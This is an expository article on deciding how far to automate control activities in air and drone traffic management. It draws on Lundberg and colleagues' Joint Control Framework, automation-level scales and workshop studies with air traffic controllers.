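# Deciding how far to automate each control activity, and how optimising within one frame removes the human

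## Control activities, degrees of automation and frames

In systems design, function allocation means deciding which parts of a job people do and which parts machines do. Psychologists and engineers have argued over it since 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better. It arises wherever a person and a machine jointly keep something running, such as an airliner, a power station, a benefits office or a program that writes code. The choice is rarely between one and the other, and most of the hard decisions concern partial automation. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defines automation as any device or system that does, partly or fully, something a person used to do partly or fully.

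*Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius, 2021) describes a scenario in which Sam, an air traffic controller, monitors drones over a city. In the late afternoon, when people are home from work and want their parcels, two delivery companies are flying drones from hubs that are close together, and their routes cross. Each drone can detect and dodge others, but dodging uses energy, makes arrival times hard to predict and goes wrong if a sensor fails. Sam therefore puts a geofence (a virtual boundary in the airspace) around each hub that lets in only the owner's drones. The two fleets still get in each other's way further out, so she moves them to different altitudes.

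Suppose a designer goes through this work piece by piece and asks whether the computer could do it. The computer could spot the crossing routes, since the simulator that the researchers built already marks predicted conflicts on the map, and it could probably draw the geofence. It could also compare the number of conflicts with a threshold to judge whether there are too many to leave alone, though somebody has to pick the threshold. Lundberg and colleagues want the designer to ask also whether the computer should do each piece. Sam would still need some automation, because a controller working by hand can manage only about 7 to 15 ordinary aircraft in a sector at once, and drones over a city would move across the screen faster and run into many more possible conflicts in a short time.

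### The control loop

To control something is to use one process to keep another within bounds. Here Sam's watching and deciding make up the first process, and the traffic is the second. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and … control systems*, describe control as a loop with three points. At the perception point the operator receives information about the process, at the decision point the operator chooses what to do, and at the action point the operator can affect the process. The process then changes, partly because of the action and partly because of disturbances that nobody in the loop controls, such as a change in the wind, and the loop starts again when the operator next looks.

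Sam went round it twice. She saw the conflicts, decided to keep each fleet away from the other's hub, and drew the geofences. Then she looked at the effect, found that some conflicts remained, and changed the altitudes.

The operator also does not always set the pace of the loop. When two aircraft need the same runway, the controller has to see the problem, choose a response and give the instruction before the second aircraft arrives, because even a good decision is useless once it is too late to act on it.

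A control activity is one thing that someone or something does in this loop to keep the process where it should be, such as noticing a conflict, choosing a plan or approving a command. Control activities range from steering a single drone to deciding what the traffic system is for, and Lundberg and Johansson sort them into six levels of control.

The analyst chooses how large an activity to assess, and that choice can completely change how autonomous a machine appears. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with the driverless cars that entered the Urban Challenge, a race run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Some of the cars could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. Such a car was semi-autonomous at best when measured against the whole race, but fully autonomous when measured against the task of following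 an empty road. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough, so calling a system "automated" conveys very little unless the reader knows which activity is meant.

### A scale with ten steps

The degree of automation of a control activity is how much of it the machine does, from none to all. The best-known attempt to number the degrees is in Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of underwater vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. A robot that did the whole job unaided would have been useful, but nobody at the time knew how to build one for such a demanding environment, so they needed a way to describe the partial help that a computer could already give.

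Their original table was three pages long, with separate columns for what the person and the computer do, and arrows between them. Most later authors reproduce a condensed list that keeps only the computer's side. Each numbered step in that list is a level of automation. The right-hand column of the table below adds back what the person does, using Sam's crossing routes as the example.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for Sam |
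|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Find a remedy and apply it |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Choose among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Take it or find another |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Say yes or no |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time | Say no in time |
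| 7 | Carries it out, then always reports | Read the report |
| 8 | Carries it out and reports only if asked | Ask |
| 9 | Carries it out and reports only if its own rules call for a report | Read whatever arrives |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Further down the table, the computer does more and communicates less until, in Lundberg and Johansson's phrase, "only a silent black (autonomous) box remains".

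Levels 5 and 6 can each appear on the screen as a single button, but they differ in what happens when the operator isn't paying attention. If Sam is on the phone when the computer proposes new altitudes, the drones stay where they are at level 5 but move at level 6.

Some of the scale's weaknesses come from the way people have used it. Sheridan and Verplank wrote in the table's title that the levels applied to "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues show that, over the years, researchers applied them to whole systems and teams of people and machines. Sheridan later remarked, with some surprise, that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone had expected.

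Johnson and colleagues also doubt that a higher level always gives the machine more power. At level 3 the computer only shortens a list of options, but if Sam has no other way to learn what the options are, the computer has already made much of the decision. The National Research Council's panel, which applied the same ten levels to air traffic control, also warned that they are relative descriptions and do not form a strict ranking. The level numbers are useful for naming a design but are poor evidence of whether the person or the machine has more control.

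### Four functions, each with its own degree

A single scale cannot describe a system that automates one function heavily and another very little. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions, each with its own degree of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. These closely follow the control loop, with perception split into the first two functions.

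A tool that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts collects the position, heading and speed of every aircraft in the sector (acquisition). It then calculates how long each pair has until the two come too close, and ranks the pairs by urgency (analysis). The degree of automation is high for both functions. The controller works out which aircraft should turn and tells the pilot by radio, so the degree is close to zero for deciding and acting, and no single level of automation describes the whole arrangement.

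Deciding and acting, the last two functions, can also be automated to different degrees. Suppose the controller still works out the turn alone but sends it to the cockpit over a data link with one keystroke. Acting is now largely automatic, while deciding is as manual as before.

The National Research Council's panel had made a similar division two years earlier, with separate scales for information, decisions and carrying out decisions. It listed six things a machine can do with raw data, including filtering and combining it, cross-checking the sensors and attaching an estimate of confidence. This division shaped the council's recommendations. The council recommended highly automated tools for gathering, integrating and presenting information, and addressed the automation of decisions separately.

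The functions are less separate in practice than in theory, though. One kind of filtering that the panel described omits aircraft from the display if the software classes them as irrelevant. The controller decides without help, but only about the aircraft shown, so automating acquisition in this way also automates a fair amount of the deciding.

Automating one function can also create new work. Lundberg and Johansson note that when a control room gets a conflict-detection window, the older displays usually stay. The controller then has to choose quickly which source of information to use. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already argued that automation changes what people do as well as taking some of it over. A designer who automates noticing conflicts is probably wrong to assume that every other activity stays the same.

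### In, on and out of the loop

A person is "in the loop" when no action goes ahead without their approval, "on the loop" when the machine acts while the person watches and can step in, and "out of the loop" when the person has no part in control while the system is running.

Levels 1 to 5 of the ten-step scale keep Sam in the loop, and level 6 puts her on the loop. Level 10 puts her out of the loop, and for most purposes so do levels 8 and 9, since she may never hear of an action she would have wanted to stop. At level 7, she is on the loop only if the report arrives while the change can still be reversed and she has a control that reverses it; otherwise she can only read the report.

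In one entry of Sheridan and Verplank's table, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action, but, as Johnson and colleagues noticed, the scheme has no stop command.

Phrases such as "in the loop" describe a person's place in one control activity better than they describe the person. Sam is in the loop when she draws the geofences around the two delivery hubs. She is deliberately left out of it when the drones dodge each other, because steering them one by one would leave her no time to plan. A claim that a system "has a human in the loop" therefore needs to specify which loop. Lundberg and Johansson add that real control rooms tend to have several pieces of automation, some of which were added later and do not exchange data with the rest, and that the operator's position can differ from one to the next.

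### Frames

So far, Sam and the designer who reviewed her work have both assumed that the trouble over the city is drones getting in each other's way. In doing so, they settled what kind of situation this is without asking the question.

Donald Schön, an American scholar of the professions, made framing central to his account of expertise. He watched and interviewed architects, psychiatrists, social workers and jazz musicians at work. *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) describes how such people decide what the problem is before they solve it. A frame is the answer they take for granted to "what kind of situation is this?", and it determines what they measure and which actions they consider. Reframing means replacing that answer with another, which leads them to consider different goals, measures and actions.

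A child is late for school three mornings in a row. The parents treat this as a sleep problem, so they bring bedtime forward, buy a louder alarm clock and monitor when the child gets up. The child is now up by half past six but still arrives late, because another pupil waits at the school gate every morning and the child hangs back until the bell has gone. A better alarm clock would not have revealed this. Once the parents see the problem as fear, they ask different questions (who stands at the gate, and since when) and take different actions, such as ringing the teacher.

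Frames can shape what people do without anyone having chosen them. CHISE's encyclopedia entry *Donald Schön* recounts Schön's example of calling a troubled inner-city neighbourhood "blight". People who use the word then act as they would against a disease. Schön thought such descriptions are usually implicit and only half conscious, which makes them hard to argue with.

People mostly find out that a frame is wrong by acting on it. A practitioner tries something within the frame and watches the results, including unintended ones. Schön says that the situation "talks back". If the results are unwelcome, the practitioner changes the frame and tries again. In Bennett's interview with him, *Reflective Conversation with Materials*, Schön says that in design generally, no direct path leads from the designer's intention to the outcome, and the designer's understanding of the problem shifts with each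 move.

According to a review of the book, *The Reflective Practitioner (Part II)*, practitioners also judge a frame by asking whether they can solve the problem as they have set it, whether they like the result, whether the situation is now coherent, whether the frame fits their basic values and theories, and whether it keeps the inquiry moving. Solving the problem very well answers only the first question, a test the parents with the alarm clock would have passed.

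In Sam's frame, the problem is conflicts between drones in the air, and the way to manage it is to count those conflicts and adjust geofences and altitudes. Someone who saw the same traffic as a danger to the people below would want to know where the crowds are, which a map of routes and conflicts does not show.

A designer who works through Sam's job has to decide how far to automate each control activity, including which activities the machine should do entirely because a person would be slower or more often wrong. The designer also has to understand why a series of sensible choices can leave nobody in control. The software might first mark conflicts, then rank the remedies, then apply the best one unless Sam objects, and finally apply it without waiting for her. Each change could reduce the number of conflicts, but after the last one, nobody would be responsible for asking whether conflicts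 were the right thing to count.

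## How to break a piece of work into control activities

A designer who wants to automate parts of Sam's job first needs a list of the parts. The Joint Control Framework, which Lundberg and Johansson developed for work that people and machines control together, is a method for making one. It gives a fuller list than the easiest method, which is to watch Sam and write down what she does. Watching her would show only that she draws two geofences and changes some altitudes, and would omit how she found out that the routes crossed and why she thought the crossing was worth acting on.

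The analyst records what the operator perceives, decides and does, when each of these happens, and what kind of thinking it takes. The analyst plots this on a diagram that Lundberg and Johansson call the Score. It looks a little like sheet music, with six parallel lines, one for each level of control, and time running from left to right. Each dot is a perception point, a decision point or an action point.

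### From a recording to a Score

The analyst begins by mapping the processes and working out who controls what. A controller with two aircraft starts with two processes, and much of the skill lies in merging them into one plan. Human and machine can also swap roles. When a ground-proximity system issues a pull-up command, the pilot can in practice only obey, so for that moment the machine is controlling the pilot. For the drone study, Lundberg and colleagues mapped one main process, the traffic of the two delivery services, and left out outside disturbances and the inner workings of the automation.

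Next, the analyst goes through a recording and lays out the points in time order, noting what the operator saw, decided or did at each. The levels can be rough at this stage. The analyst then divides the sequence into episodes. In some, the operator is diagnosing, that is, working out whether to step in at all. In others, the operator is pursuing a particular goal by restricting the traffic.

The last step is to review every point and settle its level. The researchers also ask at this stage whether a computer could and should do the activity. Lundberg and Johansson recommend a first look at the levels before drawing the Score, but in the drone study the careful placing came at the end. The order probably matters little, since they expect analysts to return to each step.

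Lundberg and Johansson place an action on a level by what the control does to the traffic. This rule prevents the common mistake of putting every action on the lowest level just because levers and buttons are physical objects. A lever that sets the speed of one drone belongs on level 1, but one that sets how the automation balances two goals belongs on level 4.

### The six levels of control

| Level | What the operator settles there | Example from drone traffic |
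|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | The trouble is two delivery services getting in each other's way |
| 5. Effect goals | What effect to aim for | No conflicts between the services above the hubs |
| 4. Values | How much is enough, and what to give up for it | Whether there are enough conflicts to justify stepping in |
| 3. Generic plans | Which reusable plan to apply | A geofence that lets in only the hub owner's drones |
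| 2. Implementation | How to fit the plan to this place, time and equipment | Moving the geofence so that it covers this particular hub |
| 1. Physical | Where an object is and what it does next | Steering one drone to the left |

The top two levels cover why the operator is acting, the middle two what she wants done, and the bottom two how to do it. Neighbouring levels are easy to confuse. A plan is generic if Sam could reuse it over another hub, and it becomes implementation once she adjusts it to the streets below. "Fewer conflicts" is an effect goal, while the number of conflicts she will accept is a value.

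Lundberg and Johansson took most of this ladder from earlier models of control, chiefly the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which usually has five levels and starts with the system's purpose. They added frames above purpose because an operator has to decide what is going on before any purpose applies.

A level of control is different from a level of automation. *Reduced autonomy workspace (RAW)* (Nylin, Johansson Westberg and Lundberg, 2022) puts the two on the axes of a grid and argues that work at any level of control can have any level of automation. For example, one computer may carry out a plan it was given, while another sets its own goals and makes new plans. If neither asks anyone first, both have the same level on the ten-step automation scale, although the second has taken over far more of the thinking.

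The Score can also show a mismatch between what operators must decide and what their screens display. Lundberg and Johansson analysed an earlier design for city drones in which a heat map displayed congestion. The operator could set a limit on congestion directly, and the system then let fewer drones take off. The operator saw, decided and acted on level 4. Without the heat map, the decision would stay on level 4, but the operator would have to work out the congestion from the positions of individual drones on level 1.

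### The drone traffic study

The study came out of *UTM CITY*, a Linköping University project with LFV, Sweden's air navigation service, on managing heavy drone traffic over cities with a person still in the loop. No such traffic existed to observe, so the researchers wrote scenarios of future work, discussed them with people from aviation and played one through in a simulator. They wanted a way to describe how much freedom a design leaves to the people who work with it, so that designers could assess this while still working on the design.

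Four people came to the first workshop. Three worked with air traffic control, two of them also as airport managers, and the fourth handled incidents and airport equipment and flew drones as a hobby. They put geofences into a simulated city, watched the traffic change and talked about what could go wrong. From the video, the researchers identified 19 potential problem situations and sorted them into four themes:

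- regular traffic, such as delivery drones and arriving aircraft
- disturbances, such as bad weather, noise and rogue drones
- scheduled events, such as a football match
- unscheduled events, such as a fire or a police operation

A phrase that kept coming up was "the Computer in Brussels", the participants' name for a central automated system whose instructions they simply follow.

The researchers turned this material into five scenarios, two about running the traffic and three about planning the airspace beforehand. They listed the arguments for and against each design and chose one scenario to develop, based on how feasible and new it was. The chosen scenario follows Sam through a working day. An ambulance helicopter approaches the hospital, so she sets up a temporary geofence and sends drones round it, clockwise at the lower altitude and anticlockwise at the higher one. Later she deals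 with the two delivery hubs, whose routes cross, and in the evening she has to keep other drones away from a football stadium where a television company is filming.

In the second workshop, held by video, five people with a background in air traffic control worked through this scenario and discussed the helicopter at length. One participant pointed out that it might land somewhere other than the hospital, in which case a geofence around the helipad would be in the wrong place. They also noticed that nobody had specified which traffic has priority or who decides. They worried that a human operator might not have time to react, and concluded that someone would then have to automate or delegate the task.

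These questions about time led the researchers to look closely at the scenario's two hubs. Their simulator generates a continuous stream of drones for each delivery service. Each service plans its flights and negotiates them with a simulated control authority. When the operator adds a geofence or changes an altitude, the services must renegotiate the plans they are already flying. The simulator predicts conflicts from the drones' positions and speeds, and the operator can run time forward to see how the traffic will develop.

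### Three minutes and 23 seconds

The researchers made one change to the original scenario before recording the episode. Sam originally dealt with conflicts that had already arisen in the air. In the recorded version, the two services have approval but have not started flying, and the operator uses the simulator to sort out their routes.

The operator adds the two services to the map and immediately sees that their routes cross. Inspecting each plan shows that both use the same altitudes, which strengthens the suspicion of a conflict but does not confirm it. The operator then starts the simulated traffic, runs it forward until it is fully developed and zooms in on each hub. The table gives nine of the episode's 32 entries.

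| Time | Type | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:16 | Decision | 6. Frames | The crossing routes could bring the two services into conflict |
| 1:08 | Perception | 2. Implementation | Conflicts appear on the map |
| 1:33 | Decision | 5. Effect goals | Aim for no conflicts between the services above the hubs |
| 1:36 | Decision | 4. Values | There are enough conflicts to justify stepping in |
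| 1:47 | Action | 3. Generic plans | Add a geofence at each hub that lets in only its own drones |
| 2:14 | Decision | 6. Frames | The remaining trouble comes from both services using the same altitudes |
| 2:40 | Action | 2. Implementation | Change the flight levels of one service |
| 3:06 | Perception | 2. Implementation | Run time forward to check for new conflicts |
| 3:23 | Decision | 6. Frames | The services no longer conflict |

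At the hubs, drones of the same service came into conflict with each other as they took off and landed, and drones of the other service could also fly across. At 1:33 the operator framed this as a problem between the services. A geofence that admits all of a hub's own drones doesn't keep them apart, so this frame determined which conflicts the operator would try to remove.

In the full record, all six actions and all 15 perceptions are on levels 2 and 3. All ten decisions are on levels 4 to 6, and half of them concern the frame. The remaining entry is the goal the operator had from the start, an efficient airspace with few or no conflicts. The operator repeatedly judges the situation as a whole, does something fairly concrete, looks at the result on the map and then judges the whole again. Lundberg and colleagues count four such rounds in under three and a half minutes.

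A conventional task list would probably include adding the services, starting each simulation, choosing the geofences, fitting them to the hubs and changing the altitudes. It would omit the decisions that conflicts between the services were the problem and that there were too many of them. A designer working from that list could automate everything on it without noticing that anyone had made those decisions.

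The bottom line of the Score has no actions because the design does not let the operator steer individual drones. The simulator also displayed nothing on levels 4 to 6. It marked the conflicts but did not measure whether there were too many, so the operator had to judge this by eye each time.

The decision points need more caution than the others. A recording shows where someone zooms in and when a geofence appears, but an analyst has to infer what the person was thinking. Three of the ten decisions are timed at 1:33, and it is hard to believe that anyone settled a frame, a goal and a threshold in the same second. The researchers say they played the scenario several times themselves, and do not report that a working controller ran the recorded version. The episode shows convincingly that the task includes decisions about goals and frames, but it is weak evidence of how often a controller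 on duty would return to them.

Some support comes from people who do such work. Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains*, asked eight experienced operators from air, ship and train traffic to describe how a difficult but fairly ordinary situation would unfold. The operators wrote their perceptions, decisions and actions on sticky notes and arranged them along a timeline, and the researchers later turned these into Scores. In all three kinds of traffic, the operators took in information mostly on the lowest level and made decisions on higher ones. Trade-offs on level 4 were rare in these episodes, though, whereas the drone operator made three decisions on that level. The study also covered only one situation for each kind of traffic, and its timings came from discussion.

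The drone study is a single case. Lundberg and colleagues rate the realism of their simulation as medium and that of the scenarios as low, although the controllers in the workshops found the events believable. Nobody has tested the resulting design in the field. According to *UTM City*, a description of the simulator, the platform has also helped people plan and manage real drone traffic, but that is evidence about the software and only weak evidence that the study divided up the operator's work correctly. When the framework first appeared, Lundberg and Johansson had not yet taken it through a complete design cycle or measured how much effort it takes compared with other methods.

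The effort could be considerable, because the episode has an entry about every six seconds, and an eight-hour shift at that rate would produce some 4,500 entries. Analysts therefore have to pick out critical episodes, and they can miss what happens in the quiet hours between them.

### How large an activity should be

A Score does not yet give the designer a list of control activities, because most activities take in several points. Between 1:02 and 1:33 the drone operator looked at the traffic six times, and all six belong to one activity, finding out where the conflicts are. Grouped in this way, the episode contains perhaps seven activities:

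1. finding out where the conflicts are
2. deciding which kind of conflict is the problem
3. setting the goal
4. judging whether there are too many conflicts
5. choosing a type of restriction
6. fitting the restriction to the place
7. checking the result

Another analyst might group the points a little differently, but should still keep apart those that call for different kinds of thinking.

If the designer divides the work too coarsely and treats the whole episode as one activity, "resolving conflicts", everything in it gets the same degree of automation. Suppose the designer chooses level 5 on the ten-step scale, where the computer proposes a remedy and Sam approves it. This automates more than it seems to, because the computer now also finds the conflicts, decides which of them count and sets the threshold, and Sam gets a say only at the end.

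Real designs rarely fit one level of automation. In 2026, Lundberg, Duchevet and Spyrou assessed six concepts for digital assistants in aviation and found that most spanned several levels. Adding the levels of control to the analysis showed where the main thinking took place and whether the person or the AI was doing it. *Designing by Degree* asked experts to compare three ways of dividing work between people and an uncrewed naval vessel. The experts thought that a mixture of levels across the stages of a decision came closest to operational, regulatory and technical reality, but nobody measured whether the mixed design performed better.

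Cutting the work too finely causes a different problem, because the pieces may depend on each other. Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*, presented a small group of air traffic controllers with a situation in which one aircraft crossed the paths of three others. A digital assistant offered to take charge of the crossing aircraft and resolve its conflicts. The controllers saw little value in this, even though a single aircraft looks like a natural unit to hand over on the screen. The pilot of any of the other aircraft could request a new route at any moment and upset the assistant's plan, and the controllers did not know how the assistant would respond.

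The same controllers helped to design a task that they were happy to delegate. A flight from Norway to Poland has to go round a restricted area, and it may be half an hour before it can turn onto a shorter, direct route. The assistant would keep checking whether the direct route was clear of the restricted area and alert the controller when it was. The controller would then spend about ten seconds checking that route for conflicts with other aircraft.

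Both checks are on level 2 and use tools the controllers already have, yet the controllers trusted the assistant with only one. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that this reflects either how far the controllers trusted each tool or the goals behind the checks, since a shorter route serves efficiency and avoiding conflicts serves safety. It may also have mattered that a restricted area tends to stay where it is during a flight, while the surrounding traffic can change after the assistant has checked it.

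In their comparison of air, ship and train traffic, Lundberg and colleagues had already proposed a unit between the single vehicle and the traffic as a whole, which they call a "process-in-focus". It consists of one or more vehicles that the operator groups because they share a problem, such as two aircraft on course to come too close. This is a sensible boundary for an episode because it keeps together vehicles that can disrupt each other's plans. But the operator draws the boundary, and it depends on the frame. An automated monitor that groups the traffic differently may work against the operator, even if both handle their own version of the problem correctly.

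Dividing work very finely can also separate looking from deciding. Each of the drone operator's six looks at the traffic between 1:02 and 1:33 would be easy to automate, and a computer could well do it faster. But by zooming in on the hubs, the operator discovered two kinds of conflict and could choose which to tackle. If a computer did the looking and passed on only a total, the operator would still have to decide what to do but would no longer see that there were two kinds of conflict to choose between.

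## How to decide whether, and how far, to automate each activity

Once the designer has listed the control activities, the test for each is whether it "could and should be automated", as Lundberg and colleagues put it. They later ask more bluntly, "couldn't the computer in Brussels do this as well?"

The researchers treat the controllers' phrase as a figure of speech and name no particular machine. Because controllers simply obey this central system, asking whether it could take on another activity also means asking whether controllers should give up a decision.

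Whether a computer could perform an activity and whether it should are separate questions. A computer could easily rank parcel deliveries above quiet streets, but that is for the city to decide. A controller might be very glad for a computer to clear the airspace around an ambulance helicopter, but the computer might have no information about where the helicopter will land.

### Whether a computer could do it

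Whether to automate an activity often depends on how much time there is to act, as it did for the controllers who doubted that a person could react fast enough to the helicopter. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), by Kirwan of the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, describes a less extreme case. When a storm closes both the destination and the back-up airport, a crew needs 12 to 15 minutes to find another. They have to consider fuel, runways, ground-handling contracts and how the passengers will complete their journeys. A prototype assistant called COMBI finds up to three candidates in less than a minute. A fast computer does not speed up everything else, though, and drones need time to get out of the helicopter's way whether a person or a computer gives the order.

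The other familiar argument for automation is the number of aircraft. A city could have hundreds of drones in the air, far more than the 7 to 15 aircraft that a controller can handle by hand. This is a strong argument for automating the lowest levels of control and a weak one for automating the highest, because doubling the number of drones at least doubles the number of encounters to avoid without doubling the number of goals the city needs.

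Reliability depends on the tool and the conditions in which people use it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) notes that machine learning performance depends heavily on data and can be affected by a change in operating context. A conflict detector that works well over one city in summer may do worse over another in winter. The designer therefore needs evidence from traffic like Sam's, not just a good average from somewhere else.

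A computer cannot do some activities because nobody has defined them well enough. The workshop participants discussed how to measure the quality and safety of the airspace, and which indicators to use. If the people involved have no measure of noise, or each measures it differently, a computer cannot tell whether there is too much. Lundberg and colleagues note that this also limits the human operator. But Sam can at least look at the map and form an opinion, as the operator in the recorded episode did.

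How far to automate an activity also depends on whether people can check the result. EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. Otherwise, they should qualify it to a standard that matches the risk. A designer can therefore use a less reliable computer if its output is easy to check. But automation saves much work only if the check is much easier than the task. A controller can check one direct route in seconds, but checking a plan that separates four aircraft probably takes most of the thinking needed to make it.

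Any judgement about what a machine can do goes out of date. Fitts's list came from work on air traffic control, and *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* criticises it as rigid because new technology can overturn its categories. Kirwan notes that Fitts left most of the hard mental work to people, including recognising patterns and interpreting noisy data. Machines now do a good deal of both, so designers should reassess any activity they judged a few years ago to be beyond a computer.

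A designer who asks only this half of the question ends up with what Kirwan calls the "left-over principle". People get the tasks that the machine cannot easily do, whether or not they can do those tasks or could take over if the machine failed.

### Whether it should

Whoever sets a goal needs a mandate to do so. In the drone scenario, a delivery company wants efficient routes and the city's planners want less noise, so one of them has to give way. Sam isn't free to set the goal as she likes either, because she works within rules made by regulators and the local government. Before automating a decision about goals or trade-offs, the designer has to find out whose decision it currently is. If it belongs to the city council, Sam's employer cannot automate it on the council's behalf.

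The controllers in the second workshop found a case where nobody had laid down which traffic has priority, so the decision belonged to no one. Sam could manage for a while by telephoning people and using her judgement. A program can't run without a ranking, so the programmer would have to supply one, probably without a mandate.

Lundberg and colleagues hold that whoever has the mandate to set a goal is also accountable for setting one that others can follow. EASA proposes two questions that regulators can ask applicants: who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, and is the expected human role realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations? An arrangement can satisfy the first question but not the second if, for example, Sam is officially responsible for every change of altitude but has only about four seconds and a flashing symbol to judge it by. It would be fairer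 to hold the people who set the computer's rules responsible. If they would refuse that responsibility, their refusal suggests a problem with the design.

Control at one level can also restrict control at the levels above and below it. Steering individual drones would use up the time Sam needs for planning. In turn, if the city makes clearing the way for ambulances a fixed goal and leaves the computer to carry it out, Sam may be unable to exempt a police drone that should stay where it is.

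The plans built into a system can have the same effect. The researchers' first concept assumed free flight, in which drones choose their own paths outside restricted areas. When a workshop participant raised the low-flying helicopter, one possible remedy was to give it a dedicated tube of airspace. A control system built around free flight may not support tubes, so Sam could see what she needs but have no way to request it. The designer should therefore judge each activity together with those above and below it, because automating one may remove a person's means of exercising control at another level.

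What people want from their work also matters. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that human autonomy involves trade-offs between what technology makes possible and what people find meaningful. They also consider reversing the usual arrangement, so that a skilled operator who enjoys direct control does the steering while the automation works on level 4 and reports how well the traffic is doing on measures such as noise or delay. This would not suit a city with hundreds of drones, but it shows that automation doesn't have to start at the lowest level.

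When a person is too slow for an activity and a computer is too unreliable or has no mandate, the designer can try to move the activity to another time. Lundberg and colleagues did this by having the operator, Sam, sort out the two delivery services before take-off. She had minutes for a decision she would have had to make in seconds in the air, partly because of the automation that flew the drones afterwards.

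### What air traffic controllers would hand over

Sweden expects more air traffic and a shortage of staff to manage it. Lundberg and colleagues designed the Digital Enroute Air Traffic Management Assistant (DEMA) for flights between airports. This is the assistant whose offer to resolve conflicts the controllers disliked. Two controllers with 25 and 35 years of experience attended the workshop in person, along with a third person who had the training but had never worked in operations. Another controller took part online, and a further expert joined for the design session. Two controllers tried two prototypes in a simulator, and the group then discussed them and designed a third. Each message from DEMA had a timer, and if the controller did nothing before it ran out, DEMA took a default action.

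In the first prototype, DEMA made contact from a neighbouring sector to coordinate a route that passed close to the controller's own sector. The participants found this workable but complained that it presented too much detail about traffic they were not responsible for.

The second prototype offered to take over a flight crossing the paths of three others. The controllers had doubts about how it would cope when a pilot asked for a new route, and they worried about losing skill if DEMA dealt with most conflicts and returned a few difficult ones to them. They also thought it displayed the wrong information. It highlighted the conflict, which they would already have known about from working in that sector, but they wanted to know which parameters DEMA would consider and how flexible it would be if one of the other aircraft changed its plans.

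The controllers wanted less information about the traffic for work at the sector boundary, but more about the assistant for conflict resolution, because they would have to predict its actions to plan around them. A designer who answers every complaint about information by adding detail to the display will sometimes make matters worse.

The third concept is the watch for a direct route past a restricted area. The group designed it and tried it out on the same day. The controller deals with DEMA twice, to give the instruction and when the route becomes available, instead of testing the route repeatedly. Pilots would notice little difference, since a controller with enough time would have found the same route.

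This concept passed, and conflict resolution did not, for reasons that fit the test quite well. A computer could do the watching, because the existing system already has a tool for it. The result is easy to check. Nobody's mandate changes, since the controller still decides whether the aircraft turns. If DEMA misses the moment, the flight burns more fuel than necessary but stays just as far from other aircraft, whereas a mistake in conflict resolution affects safety.

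The workshop involved only a handful of people on one day, so it cannot show how most controllers would react, and it did not measure whether the third concept saved time. It is useful for the reasons participants gave. For example, people who had just tried the concept objected that other aircraft might change course, which would have been easy to miss in a table of tasks.

### Scales for setting the degree

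If the answer to both halves of the test is "yes, partly", the designer has to decide how much the machine will do. The ten-step scale offers one set of choices. EASA developed another for AI in European aviation, with six categories in Kirwan's summary.

| EASA level | What the AI does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the user with machine learning, as some systems already do | Deciding and acting |
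| 1B | Assists the user's thinking, much like advanced automation | Deciding and acting |
| 2A | Completes tasks on request, under a fixed division of work | Directing the AI and overseeing it |
| 2B | Takes the initiative, negotiates and shares tasks that can change hands | Working with the AI towards a shared goal |
| 3A | Runs the operation | Watching, and stepping in when necessary |
| 3B | Runs everything | Nothing, since the person cannot intervene |

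Kirwan places the important threshold between 2A and 2B, because no AI in civil aviation yet negotiates with pilots and changes priorities on its own initiative. EASA's guidance of March 2024 distinguishes the two levels by allocation scheme and allocation pattern. The scheme is every task that the person or the AI may ever have, and the pattern is who has which task at a given moment. For example, an AI that manages altitude might control only speed during the cruise and also the flaps during the climb, but never anything that does not affect altitude. The scheme is fixed at both levels. At 2A the designers also define the pattern in advance, while at 2B it can change during the flight.

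EASA adds that a task may pass from the pilot to the AI and back, but the two must never have it at once. In its example of 2B, the pilot and the AI manage a descent together. The AI is responsible for speed and the pilot for the aircraft's attitude and trim, so the pilot leaves the throttles alone. The rule is sensible for any shared system. It is safer for the designer to decide first which tasks the computer may never do, and then how the remaining tasks will pass between human and computer.

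The categories describe a relationship and can hide differences that matter to the controller. Kirwan puts the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype for control towers, at 2A. It suggests the order in which aircraft should use a runway and, if the controller does nothing for a short time, implements it. On the ten-step scale that is level 6, where the person can only veto. An assistant that waited for the controller to agree could also count as 2A, though a busy controller would experience it very differently. Someone who reads "2A" in a proposal should ask what the system does if the controller doesn't respond.

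EASA's 2024 guidance stops at level 2. In June 2026, EASA released for comment a proposed new issue of the guidance (EASA, 2026) that also explores level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, into five levels based on the user's role. The user can be an operator who directs the agent, a collaborator who shares the planning and work with it, a consultant who gives advice when the agent asks, an approver who hears from the agent only when something is risky or needs permission, or an observer who watches.

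Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. This is the same as the distinction between what a company should automate and what it could. A company that buys a more capable agent does not have to move its staff from collaborator to observer, although it will be tempted to.

These names can be confusing when a designer uses them alongside another scale. On the ten-step scale, a computer that needs approval for each action is at level 5, and the person is still in the loop. Feng and colleagues' approver is the second most distant of their five roles, because the agent does most things without asking. "The human approves" could describe either arrangement, so a specification should state which actions need approval.

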